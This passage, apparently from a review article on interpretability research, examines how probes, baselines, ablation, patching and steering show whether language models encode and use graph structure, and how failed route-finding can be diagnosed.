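Researchers could test the previous-token copying explanation with the lists of random neighbour pairs that both groups used for some graphs. In these lists, only the second word of each pair directly follows a neighbour. If the graph still appeared when researchers averaged over first words alone, copying could not be the whole explanation.

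### A wrong answer can come with informative scores

Even a sound probe may have an unfair advantage over the model's answer. The probe learns from labelled examples, while the model's answer is just the option with the highest score. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example in which the answer is wrong even though the scores contain all the information needed to correct it.

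Suppose the right first move in the six-node graph is B in half of the problems and C in the other half. The model always scores B at 0. It scores C at −1 when C is right and −2 when B is right.

| Right move | Score for B | Score for C | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | −2 | B |
| C | 0 | −1 | B |

If the hidden state encodes the right move, a probe will find that move every time the model answers wrongly, and the model will seem to have lost the answer between the hidden state and the output. But anyone could also work out the right move from the model's scores every time, since adding 1.5 to C's score would correct every error and leave every correct answer unchanged.

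Ravulapalli and Chadha express the general point with conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the right answer $Z$:

$$H(Z\mid R)\le H(Z\mid S)\le H(Z\mid \hat Z)$$

$R$ is the final hidden state, $S$ the scores of the candidate answers and $\hat Z$ the top-scoring answer. Only the difference between the first two terms measures the information lost between the hidden state and the scores, and comparing a probe with the top answer does not estimate that difference.

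One proposed test is to train one decoder on the hidden state and another on the candidate scores from the same questions, then compare the decoders on questions with a new wording. The comparison uses *log loss*, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong predictions. If the hidden-state decoder is reliably better, including on the model's errors, the scores have probably lost information.

They tried this on Pythia-1.4B, asking it to recall which of six items in the prompt belonged to a given name. On 193 errors from the fully trained model, the difference in log loss between the hidden-state decoder and the score decoder was −0.007, slightly in favour of the score decoder, with a 95 percent interval from −0.179 to 0.162. They therefore found no evidence of lost information. But the test was weak, because on these errors the hidden-state decoder was right only 14.0 percent of the time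 and the score decoder 18.1 percent, while picking one of the six items at random would be right about 17 percent of the time.

The right item ranked second in only 43 of the 193 cases, so most of the errors were not near misses either. The scores may still contain information when the right item ranks low, because a decoder can use all of them.

This objection applies to some of the dissociations described earlier. A model that answers "yes" to every question behaves like the one in the example, so the fair comparison for its probe is a classifier trained on the model's scores for "yes" and "no". The planning study has the same problem. Probing an earlier layer does not avoid it, since the model's scores may still contain the information the probe found.

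### Pairs of nodes are not independent

RSA and distance correlation treat each pair of nodes as a data point. A 16-node grid has 120 pairs, but each node belongs to 15 of them, so one unusual vector affects 15 data points. An ordinary significance test assumes the data points are independent, so it can make weak evidence look overwhelming.

A *permutation test* avoids this by shuffling whole nodes. The researcher randomly reassigns the vectors to the nodes, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

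The six mixed vectors had a distance correlation of 0.94 over 15 pairs. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about one in ten million. But there are only 720 ways to assign six vectors to six nodes, and 12 of them give the same ring, rotated or reflected, so the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 12/720, or about 0.017. A tiny graph can't provide strong statistical evidence on its own, so researchers need many graphs with different assignments of words.

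Sion had a similar problem with paired graphs. He had assumed that a probe with no information would get both members of a pair right 25 percent of the time, but it can do so 50 percent of the time if its two predictions always differ. When he simulated such a probe, the 25 percent threshold produced a false discovery every time. He replaced the threshold with a test that randomly flipped the sign of each family's average result, and the false-discovery rate stayed between 2.2 and 2.5 percent, within the intended 2.5 percent limit.

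A permutation test can show that the vectors are related to the graph, but neighbour averaging would pass it too. Partial correlation can address that by removing the part of the relationship that a third measure explains:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the distance between two words' vectors, $y$ is the distance between the words in the graph, and $z$ is their *co-occurrence*, a measure of how often they appear near each other in the prompt.

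The result depends heavily on the choice of $z$. On the twelve-node ring, setting $z$ to 1 for adjacent pairs of nodes and 0 for all other pairs lowers the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.72. Nodes two steps apart never appear next to each other in the walk, but mixing still brings their vectors closer because they share a neighbour. Controlling for shared neighbours as well explains all the variation in the vector distances, leaving nothing to correlate. A researcher who controlled only for direct co-occurrence would wrongly conclude that a global map remained.

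### Which controls have the graph studies run?

The controls differ widely between studies, and the most important remaining explanation depends on what each one measured.

| Study | Controls | Explanation still to test |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Copying baselines for accuracy; energy on rescaled vectors | Neighbour averaging as the source of the geometry |
| Lepori and colleagues | Normalised energy; the same graphs in two prompt formats | Neighbour averaging behind both scores |
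| Kowalyshyn and colleagues | Random vectors and shuffled graph labels in the interventions | A blend of two averages behind the two-graph plots |
| Matsutani and colleagues | New node names in each demonstration; erasure of random directions | An edge probe that reads traces of adjacent words |
| Dawes and colleagues | Random node labels; separate test problems | Distances that the model had already worked out in text |
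| Arghal and colleagues | Comparison with random guessing | Prediction from the cell's coordinates alone |
| The planning study | Balanced valid and invalid candidates | Clues in the wording; information in the model's scores |
| Sion | Text baseline, permuted targets, new graph families, sensitivity checks | A weak signal, or one that needs another probe or position |

The most useful addition to the walk experiments would be a neighbour-averaging baseline, which takes little compute because it needs no language model. Researchers would give each word a random vector, add the preceding word's vector at every mention, average over the same window as in the original study, and compute the same scores. If a language model's hidden states scored no higher than this baseline, the scores would be no evidence of a map beyond a record of which words had been neighbours.

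## Is the structure that probes find used by the model?

Good baselines can show that a probe has found real structure in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses the structure by changing the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether its answer changes as they predicted.

### Ablation, patching and steering

In the same six-node graph, the model is about to write the first move from A to F. Suppose its hidden state has only two coordinates, (3, 4), and a probe has found that the first coordinate is positive when C is the right move and negative when B is.

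*Ablation* removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction. Here (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the model continues from there. For a subspace with several directions, the new hidden state is

$$\mathbf{x}'=(I-P)\,\mathbf{x}$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. If the model relied on the first coordinate, it should now do worse at choosing between B and C.

Almost any damage lowers accuracy, so the researcher also removes random directions for comparison. This removal has to change the hidden states by as much as the original ablation did. Removing the same number of random directions can change them much less, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions captures almost none of that variation. The researcher can also apply the original ablation while the model does an unrelated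 task, such as translating a sentence. If the model fails at that too, the ablation has probably caused general damage.

*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one prompt into another. The researcher runs the model on a similar graph where B is the right first move, records the hidden state at the same point, say (−2, 5), and inserts it into the original run. If the answer switches from C to B, the copied state contained something that determines the move. Because patching copies the whole state, including the second coordinate, the researcher also inserts a control state from a prompt that differs just as much in wording but has C as the right move. This should leave the answer unchanged.

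*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\beta\mathbf{v}$$

Adding $\mathbf{v}=(-1,0)$ with strength $\beta=5$ changes (3, 4) to (−2, 4), and the model should then write B. A random vector of the same length should not have this effect, and the steering vector should have little effect on unrelated tasks.

### Removing distance and depth from a tree

Dawes and colleagues used ablation to test whether models need the tree structure that their probes recover. Each prompt showed a tree of three or seven nodes, drawn in text characters, and the model had to find the shortest route between two nodes, or through three nodes in a given order. The researchers tested three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and three older chat models.

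| Model | Routes exactly right | Squared error of the distance probe | Correlation of the depth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat, 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat, 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

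If all pairs of nodes in a seven-node tree were equally common, always guessing the average distance would give an error of 1.16. The written routes do not sample the pairs evenly, but the errors above 1.2 in the four weakest models suggest that the probes found at most a weak trace of distance there.

In the 14B reasoning model, the distance probe was more accurate on routes that the model got right. It also worked on trees of depth 3 and 4, although it was trained only on smaller ones. The depth probe transferred poorly, with a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3.

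A simpler explanation for this pattern is that the probes may detect only where each node name appears in the model's written answer, which is where they read the names. On a correct shortest path, the distance between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the answer. In the path A, C, E, F, for example, A and E are two places apart and two edges apart. A probe that detected only position would therefore predict distance well on correct routes and worse on wrong ones. It would also transfer to deeper trees, but it could not predict depth. Routes that double back could show whether a probe detects position or tree structure, since the same node then appears at two positions. Dawes and colleagues plot several such routes, and the tree's layout is visible in them, but they chose these examples for their quality.

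The ablation removed six directions, five for distance and one for depth, from layer 31 of the 14B reasoning model throughout its run. The test included only routes that the model had originally got right. Removing these directions lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six along which the hidden states of the chain of thought varied most. Removing the six main directions of the node tokens lowered it somewhat more.

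Those comparisons are more informative than the one with random directions. The probes' six directions lie within ten principal components that account for about 90 percent of the variance. Six random directions within those ten would account for about half of the variance on average, compared with about 0.1 percent for six random directions in the model's full 5,120-dimensional space. Removing nearly any subspace built from the main components would therefore do more damage than the random control. Dawes and colleagues also report no test of the ablation on unrelated tasks. The ablation shows that the model needs these directions to write its routes, but this may not be because they encode the tree.

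The results on mathematical problems were weaker. Dawes and colleagues took 400 solutions by each 14B model to questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and had another language model judge which steps depended on which. On these dependency graphs, the distance probe's best correlation was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.26 for the chat model. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that each ablation made wrong.

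| Directions removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75% | 6.23% |
| Depth | 3.02% | 18.36% |
| Distance | 5.49% | 33.77% |
| Depth and distance | 4.40% | 39.02% |

For the reasoning model, 5.49 percent is 20 answers out of 364, and the random ablation spoiled 10. Removing both kinds of direction did less damage than removing distance alone, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. Removing the distance directions spoiled six times as large a share of answers in the chat model as in the reasoning model, even though the chat model's distance probe was slightly weaker. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on what the probe found. Dawes and colleagues think the chat model lost more because its computation is more fragile and more concentrated in one place, not because it represents the graph better.

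### Pushing a proof towards the right graph

Zhong and colleagues tried the opposite intervention, strengthening the graph structure in the hidden states to see whether this would correct wrong answers. They had already found that the graph was about equally decodable at the start of proofs that ended in right and wrong answers. As the model wrote, the match between its hidden states and the correct graph kept improving in successful proofs but hardly changed in failed ones. This difference could be a by-product of the text, because a successful proof tends to state the right intermediate conclusions, and the hidden states reflect whatever the model has already written.

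The steering experiment used Qwen3-4B on logic problems whose answer is "true" or "false". It worked as follows:

1. The model wrote the first 384 tokens of its reasoning.
2. The researchers located the tokens where this text mentioned statements from the correct proof.
3. They calculated which small change to the hidden states of those tokens at layer 21 would bring the probes' predictions of depth, distance and edges closer to the correct graph.
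4. They applied the change, limited to 0.1 percent of the hidden states' size, and let the model continue.

In some runs they repeated the procedure later in the text. They tested 121 problems the model had originally got wrong and 121 it had got right, with three continuations of each.

| Steering applied after | Right answers on problems originally wrong | Right answers on problems originally right |
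|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47 of 363 | 332 of 363 |
| 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 | 336 |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 | 334 |

Steering repaired some proofs, but about 80 percent of the continuations on the originally wrong problems still failed. The experiment's only baseline was no steering. Because the model samples its tokens, even a tiny perturbation can change the rest of the text, and with only two possible answers, some of the changed continuations will be right by chance. Comparing steering with a random perturbation of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from this chance effect.

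The answers that were right before steering are some evidence against that explanation. If steering only disrupted the model, some of them should have become wrong, but almost all stayed right. However, right answers may be more stable than wrong ones. Steering towards a wrong graph would be a better test, because if the model uses the graph, it should reach the conclusion that the wrong graph supports.

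The result from Zhong and colleagues suggests that the model's reasoning responds to changes along the directions that the probes found. Even if the effect is specific, it doesn't show that the model had the right graph and failed to use it, because they calculated the push from the correct proof and so may have supplied information that the model lacked.

### Recombining two prompts

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, used patching to find out how models store relationships. Each prompt named three entities and stated two relationships, for example that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. The model had to answer questions such as how Carol is related to Alice. The task had 14 versions, covering family trees, orderings such as age, interactions that promote or suppress something, and equivalences. They tested 11 open-weight models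 with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could generally infer the unstated relationship, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

Qin and colleagues ran what they call a *mosaic experiment*. They recorded the hidden states of the relationship statements in two prompts at every layer, then combined parts of each. The second prompt might state that Daisy has a daughter, Eve, and Eve has a daughter, Fiona. They replaced the hidden states for the first mention of "Beth" in the first prompt with those for the first mention of "Eve" in the second, kept this mixture fixed and asked the model a question.

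The model named Alice as Eve's mother. It should have named Daisy if Eve's hidden states contained the fact that Daisy is her mother. The model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family, even though the second mention of "Beth" was unchanged. The models apparently stored a person's name separately from that person's relationships.

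The two parts combine by simple addition. For a name $n$ in a role $s$, the hidden states are approximately

$$\mathbf{a}(n,s)\approx\phi_{\text{name}}(n)+\phi_{\text{role}}(s)$$

To test this, Qin and colleagues recorded the hidden states for one name in two roles and subtracted one set from the other. This cancelled the name and left a vector for the change of role. They then took a family with different names, added the vector to one person and subtracted it from another. The models answered as if those two people had swapped places. A random vector would be very unlikely to produce such specific answers, so this is much better evidence that the models use the structure than a drop in accuracy would be.

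A further experiment tested whether models work out indirect relationships while they read. This time the two prompts differed only in their first statement:

- Alice has a daughter, Beth. Beth has a daughter, Carol.
- Alice has a mother, Beth. Beth has a daughter, Carol.

Qin and colleagues used two prompts, one in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter and one in which she is Alice's sister. They ran the model on the granddaughter prompt but replaced its hidden states for the second statement with those from the sister prompt. If the model had already worked out Carol's relationship to Alice in those states, the replacement should have made Carol a sister. If the states held only the link between Beth and Carol, Carol should have remained a granddaughter, because the link between Alice and Beth was unchanged.

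In most cases Carol remained a granddaughter. The models had stored each link separately and combined the links only when a question required it. The exceptions were mostly in the family-tree tasks, where the answers shifted towards the sister prompt and sometimes matched it closely. Qin and colleagues do not know why this happens for only some questions.

Edits could even change a link in one direction only. Attention finds earlier tokens by their *keys* and retrieves the associated *values*. After an edit to a small set of values, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. No family tree fits both answers, so the model must have looked them up separately instead of using one consistent representation of the family.

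### What pairwise links would mean for long paths

Suppose a model stored the six-node graph in the same way. The hidden states for the list of edges would contain A–C, C–E and E–F, but not the distance from A to F. A probe for edges would succeed, but the model would still have to find the entire route after it read the question. This would explain how a model can encode a graph well but fail on routes with several steps.

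Route-finding would also be harder than the family questions. The word "granddaughter" specifies two daughter links to follow, but a route question doesn't specify which links to follow, so at A the model has to consider both B and C. With two options at each of ten steps, there could be 1,024 sequences to check, although a good search would avoid most of them. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models and written reasoning help because both add capacity for this kind of search.

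All of this is inferred from tasks with three entities and two links. A model might store more than pairs when a graph is larger or when it has seen the same graph many times, and the family-tree exceptions show that something similar can happen even with three people. The small transformers in *Spectral Journey*, which were trained to find routes, seem to compute each edge's place in the whole graph before choosing a move. Repeating the transplant on chains of ten links would show whether pretrained models still store each link separately.

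### Correctness that a probe can decode but not steer

A probe might instead detect whether a search is going well. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested whether pushing the hidden states towards "correct" also makes the search succeed. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining six numbers to reach a target. The puzzle is a graph search whose nodes are sets of remaining numbers and whose edges are calculations. The model writes out its search, including where it abandons a branch and returns to an earlier state. It solved 71 percent of test problems.

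Every state in the search either can still reach the target or is a dead end. In a smaller puzzle with the numbers 2, 3 and 10 and the target 16, the move 2 × 3 = 6 leaves 6 and 10, which add up to 16. The move 10 − 2 = 8 leaves 3 and 8, which cannot reach 16. Nwadike and colleagues trained some probes to detect dead ends and others to predict whether the final answer would be right. The probes for the final answer were better than chance early in the search and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end.

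(The paper's own example of a dead end is mistaken. It starts with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and has a target of 425. After 6 × 75 = 450, the target is still reachable, because 450 − 3 × 10 + 50 ÷ 10 = 425. This may be only a slip in the illustration, but similar errors in the labels would make the dead-end results less reliable. The labels for final answers would be unaffected.)

Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with three kinds of vector: the probe's weights, the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect searches, and a vector they optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. They varied the layer, the position in the text, the strength and the number of attention heads. No version reliably helped. In the main test on attention heads, the best settings corrected five answers out of 256 problems and spoiled three or four others. Steering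 all 22 available heads with the probe's weights corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering more often mainly spoiled more answers.

At a success rate of 71 percent, the model would have initially got about 74 of the 256 problems wrong, so five corrections are few. The test could still have missed an improvement of one or two percentage points.

A likely reason for the failure is that the right move differs from problem to problem. One puzzle needs multiplication and another needs subtraction, and a single vector for "correct" can't specify which. Late in the search, the probe may also detect the consequences of good moves, such as a result that matches the target. The interventions of Zhong and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues were more specific. One used the correct graph for each problem, and the other changed a particular person's role.

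### Why a failed intervention does not prove that information is inert

In the arithmetic puzzle, steering changed the length of the model's search and how often it backtracked, but barely changed the number of right answers. Someone who measured only accuracy might have concluded that the directions had no effect.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in the total score. Dawes and colleagues ran their tree ablation on 82 questions about common ancestors from HiBench, a set of tasks on hierarchies. The 14B reasoning model answered 33 correctly both before and after the ablation, which spoiled 16 right answers and corrected 16 wrong ones. Random ablation spoiled nine and corrected eleven. With so few questions, the difference between the two ablations could be chance, but the tree ablation clearly had a large effect that the unchanged total doesn't show.

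In other cases, the model has a second copy of the information. If a researcher erases the edge C–E from the hidden states of one token, the model may still retrieve it from another mention or from an earlier layer. This is why Matsutani and colleagues erased their graph repeatedly and at every layer. The timing of the erasure also matters, since the random-walk model of Baumgartner and colleagues no longer depended on the direction words once it had moved their information elsewhere.

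The probe may also have found a direction that the model does not use. Suppose two coordinates are both positive when C is the right move and both negative when B is. A probe can use the first coordinate while the model uses only the second. Removing the first coordinate then does not change the model's move, even though the model uses the information the probe decoded.

A researcher who wants to show that a graph is inert in one situation should first show that the same edit to the graph changes the model's behaviour in another. Park and colleagues changed Llama's apparent position in a graph, and its continuation of the walk changed accordingly. The same kind of edit could be applied when the model has to answer a question about the walk. If the edit changed the continuation but not the answer, that would be much better evidence that the graph is inert during question answering than the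 correlations that Lepori and colleagues relied on.

### When the probes fail but the model succeeds

Conversely, a model can behave correctly, or respond to an edit, even when the tested probes find nothing useful. For example, a probe often missed the next dot in the vision-language model that traced every line correctly.

A simple code shows how this could happen in a graph search. Suppose C is the right move when two coordinates of the hidden state have the same sign, and B is right when their signs differ:

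| Hidden state | Right move |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | C |
| (−1, −1) | C |
| (1, −1) | B |
| (−1, 1) | B |

The average hidden state is (0, 0) for both moves. If all four states are equally common, a standard linear probe learns weights of zero and does no better than chance. A transformer can compute whether the signs match, so it could still choose the correct move every time. Flipping the sign of one coordinate would always switch its move, so an intervention would work where the probe had failed. The maze study by Arghal and colleagues found a less extreme case, in which a probe with one hidden layer decoded the map much better than a linear probe did.

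How researchers train a probe can matter as much as its form. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong solutions to mathematical problems and restarted each from several intermediate points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. Some solutions had a fatal step, after which it almost never could, while others remained recoverable throughout. The researchers then compared probe scores between the two kinds of solution. In an 8B model, a probe trained on whether final answers were right scored the solution with a fatal step higher in 76 percent of comparisons. Another probe on hidden states from the same layers, trained on how often restarted solutions succeeded, did so in only 40 percent. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels alone may not explain the reversal.

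Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to find the fatal step. In all ten runs on a 4B model, the probe did no better than a rule that used only the length of the solution. The model may still have had information about its mistakes, because whether a step counts as fatal depends partly on what the model writes afterwards, and the hidden states at that step don't necessarily determine this.

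If an edit succeeded where probes failed, that would not prove that the model had a hidden graph either. A vector added near the final layer can make the model write C by raising that token's score, even if the model encodes no edges. To rule this out, the researcher should check that the effect depends on the route. If an edit removes the edge C–E, the first move on the route from A to F should change from C to B, but the route from A to D should stay the same.

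## How should a failed graph search be diagnosed?

A model can give a wrong route for five reasons. It may not have encoded the graph, or the encoded graph may not be available at the token where the model forms its answer. If the graph is available there, the model may still not search it, or it may compute the right move but write a different one. Finally, it may choose the right move from any correct position but go off the route when it continues from its own earlier moves. The share of correct routes isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

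Before testing for a cause, researchers should check that the answers are wrong. Podstawski counted a graph colouring as correct only if it matched the one his reference program produced. Llama-3.2-1B failed this test on 30 of 150 graphs, but 14 of those 30 colourings were valid because no neighbouring nodes shared a colour. The strict standard suited his question of whether the model could follow one particular algorithm. A route-finding problem may have several shortest paths, and any of them should count as correct.

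### Tests that separate the five causes

| Cause | Test | Result that confirms it | Result that rules it out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | Probe for edges, with and without a full edge list in the prompt | The probe finds the edges only when the prompt lists them, and the list also repairs the routes | The probe beats its controls on the graphs the model fails | A full edge list, a longer sample of the graph, or training |
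| Not available | Repeat the edge list beside the question; edit an encoded edge | The edges were decodable all along, the repeated list repairs the routes, and the edit changes another behaviour but not the route | The edit makes the model take the predicted detour | The map next to the question, or worked examples |
| No search | Keep the list beside the question and move the goal further away | One-step questions stay right, but choices at forks fall to guessing; supplying the search result repairs them | First moves stay well above guessing on graphs without shortcuts | Written search, training on search steps, or a search program |
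| Not output | On the model's errors, compare a decoder of the hidden state with one of the text and one of the candidate scores; then edit the hidden state | The hidden-state decoder beats both, and the edit corrects errors that random edits do not | A decoder that passes sensitivity checks does no better than the text decoder | Another answer format, or further training of the output layer |
| Drift | Restart the model from correct positions; correct its first mistake | Single moves are right from correct positions, and a correction rescues the route | Most routes already fail at the first move | A check on each move, or a record of the position outside the model |

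An early failure can hide a later one, so the tests work best in this order. If a model that lacks the graph still writes wrong routes after receiving the full edge list, it has a further problem, and the researcher has to continue down the table.

The easiest test is to repeat the edge list beside the question. If the model then gives correct routes, it can search, and an edge probe on the original prompt helps determine whether the model had failed to encode the graph or had encoded it but could not use it. Lepori and colleagues ran a version of this test, but their explicit map also included coordinates, so a plain edge list would be a cleaner test.

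A graph can also improve a model's answers without the model using the graph's structure. *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by giving models graph information in readable form, in shuffled form or not at all. On PubMed data, the models answered 52.0 percent of questions correctly with the readable graph, 51.3 percent with the shuffled one and 19.5 percent with none, so they needed the information but hardly used its arrangement. On GoodReads data, the figures were 76.6, 34.2 and 9.8 percent, which shows that the arrangement mattered a great deal. Since a route depends entirely on which nodes are connected, a model that does equally well with shuffled edges is not finding routes through the graph.

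A researcher can test for a missing search by doing the search for the model. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* did this by adding its list of reachable facts to the prompt, which raised accuracy. In the controls, unrelated text of the same length made no difference, an incomplete list lowered accuracy, and a list that supported the wrong answer lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 22.8 percentage points. The model was therefore responding to the list's content, not just to a longer prompt.

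Qwen3.5-27B answered 35.4 percent of the questions about reachable facts correctly when it had to write its own program to list those facts, compared with 56.9 percent with ordinary written reasoning. The drop came mostly from programs that described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong facts. Across all eight tasks, the program's list was right for 325 of 1,040 questions, and the model answered all 325 correctly. Those questions may have been easier, since the model still got 30 percent of the questions about reachable facts wrong when it received a complete list. Search programs are also a limited remedy, because a program can't find the right route if the model gives it the wrong graph.

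### Two causes with the same accuracy

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models each receive 100 star graphs with two arms of eight edges. The goal is at the end of one arm, so the model must choose an arm and then follow it for seven more moves. Each graph has 17 nodes and therefore 136 pairs of nodes, 16 of which are edges. A probe that picked 16 pairs at random would recover about 12 percent of the edges.

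| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges recovered by a probe (random picks: 12%) | 96% | 96% |
| Right first move found by a probe (text baseline: 50%) | 51% | 97% |
| Routes completed with the edge list beside the question | 51 | 52 |
| Right first moves written | 50 | 98 |
| Step accuracy from correct positions | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| **Routes completed** | **50** | **50** |
| Routes completed after the researcher supplies the first move | 100 | 52 |

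Both models encode the edges, and repeating the list barely helps either, so the graph is neither missing nor unavailable. Each model makes 50 mistakes in 800 moves, which gives them the same step accuracy. Independent errors at that rate would leave about 60 routes complete, so comparing the rollouts with that figure wouldn't distinguish the models either.

The two models make their mistakes at different points. Model A guesses the arm and then follows it perfectly, so supplying the first move repairs every route. It needs a way to search, such as room to write out the path backward from the goal. In 48 graphs, Model B chooses the right arm but makes one mistake later. Supplying the first move repairs only two of its routes, whereas a program that checked each move would catch all 50 mistakes. These results don't show whether Model B also handles its own mistakes badly. Testing that would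 require restarting it from wrong positions and comparing its next moves with those it makes from correct positions at the same depth.

Suppose the probe had found the right first move on 95 of Model A's graphs instead of 51. Model A might then have computed the move without writing it. To test this, the researcher could find which move the probe reads in the hidden state and strengthen it there, without consulting the correct answer. If this corrected 42 of the 50 errors and random edits of equal size corrected three, Model A would probably be failing to output moves it had computed. Pushing the hidden state towards the known answer, as Zhong and colleagues did, would be a weaker test because it might supply information the model lacked.

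With only 100 graphs, the 95 percent interval around a score of 50 runs from about 40 to 60. Sampling error could therefore explain the difference between 51 and 50, but not the difference between 52 and 100.

In Podstawski's experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed similar shares of its runs with Prim's and Dijkstra's algorithms. In the failed runs, its first mistake with Prim's came at about move 12 on average, much later than with Dijkstra's.

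### Can a probe find the step where a solution failed?

Models A and B both turn a solvable problem into a failed route with one wrong move, so the position of that move distinguishes them. Subhnil and colleagues studied such fatal steps in written mathematics using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which each wrote 144,000 solutions to 35,854 hard problems. They divided every wrong solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and restarted the model from about every second step, usually eight times. They treated a solution as recoverable at a given step if more than 10 percent of the restarts from that step, or from any later one, reached the right answer.

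| Kind of failure | When the solution is recoverable | Share at 4B | Share at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Never, even from the start | 56% | 53% |
| Fatal step | At the start, but not after a certain step | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | At every tested step | 5% | 9% |

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe therefore added a little information, but it was worst at detecting solutions with a fatal step, the failures that most need diagnosis. In the 8B model, it rated 81 percent of these as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47 percent of the near misses.

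Finding the fatal step was harder still. The 4B probe did not beat the length rule in any run. The rule always guesses a step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution, which works fairly well because fatal steps tend to come late. On 2,289 solutions, the rule came within two steps of the fatal one 46.9 percent of the time, and the probe did so 46.3 percent of the time. Averaging the predictions of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings. In the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 40 to 43 percent, against 50 percent for the rule.

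Restarting the model worked much better. A search that tested an average of 6.6 points per solution came within two steps of the fatal step 80.4 percent of the time. That figure is inflated because the search used the same restarts that had defined the fatal step. Restarting also takes more compute than a probe, since every point requires several new continuations.

The negative result may partly reflect problems with the data. For about half of the solutions, the hidden state meant to represent the last step came from an earlier one. The labels were also noisy, as two sets of restarts on the same 815 solutions gave different failure types for 84 of them. Subhnil and colleagues think the label noise is the more serious limitation and leave open whether the hidden states encode the fatal step.

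Graph search would allow a cleaner version of the experiment. A program can calculate exactly which moves remain on a shortest path, so researchers can identify the first wrong move without estimating it. They would need restarts only to find out whether the model recovers from a detour.

### When the output layer lags behind the hidden states

A model can write the wrong move even when its last hidden state identifies the right one. The *readout*, the matrix at the end of the model, has one row of weights for each token, and a token's score is the product of that row with the hidden state. When the model chooses between C and B, only the difference between their rows matters:

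$$\text{score}(C)-\text{score}(B)=\mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{w}_C-\mathbf{w}_B)$$

Suppose the first coordinate of **h** is 1 when C is right and −1 when B is right, while the second is always 2. If C's row minus B's row is (0, −1), its dot product with **h** is always −2 and the model always writes B. A probe can learn to use the first coordinate and be right every time. Changing the difference between the rows to (1, 0) would correct the output without changing the hidden state.

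*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of this kind early in the training of the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved throughout. One test was whether the model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". At step 512 of 143,000, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's last hidden state was almost perfect, while the model's own choices were at chance. Probes that used only the prompt's words also stayed near chance, so the wording does not explain the hidden-state probe's accuracy.

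The researchers also combined hidden states from one stage of training with the readout from another. On ordinary text, Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states gave better next-token predictions with the step-1,000 readout than with the step-256 readout, so the early readout was lagging behind the hidden states. This lag doesn't fully explain the failure to choose between "are" and "is", because none of the readouts from other intermediate stages did better than chance on the step-512 states. Those states contained the information in a direction that none of those readouts used.

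He and colleagues tested whether the readout's learning speed matters by training models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The gap between a probe and the model's own output closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but not until step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. All the models ended with nearly the same loss. This is causal evidence that a slow-learning readout can delay a correct output, although changing the rate also affected how the hidden states developed. The researchers trained only one model, with 31 million parameters, at each rate.

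The study shows that a model can fail to output an answer its hidden states contain, but it is weak evidence that this explains failed routes. None of its tasks involved a graph, and the lag between hidden states and output was largest near the start of training and later mostly disappeared. Such a lag is more plausible in a small transformer trained from scratch, or in a model that has just received new tokens as node names, than in a finished chatbot. On a task about who receives an object, a probe scored 92.8 percent on Pythia-6.9B before any training, so part of the early gap on that task did not come from something the model had learned but failed to express.

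### What can outsiders diagnose in a closed model?

Researchers without access to the weights can repeat the edge list, move the goal further away and restart the model from a partial route. These tests can identify drift and show whether a failure arises before or after the model has a usable graph. They can't distinguish a graph the model never encoded from one it encoded but couldn't use, because repeating the edge list would fix both. They also can't show that a hidden state contained a move the model didn't write. If the provider reveals the probabilities of the candidate moves, researchers can at least train a decoder on them to test whether they contain the right answer.

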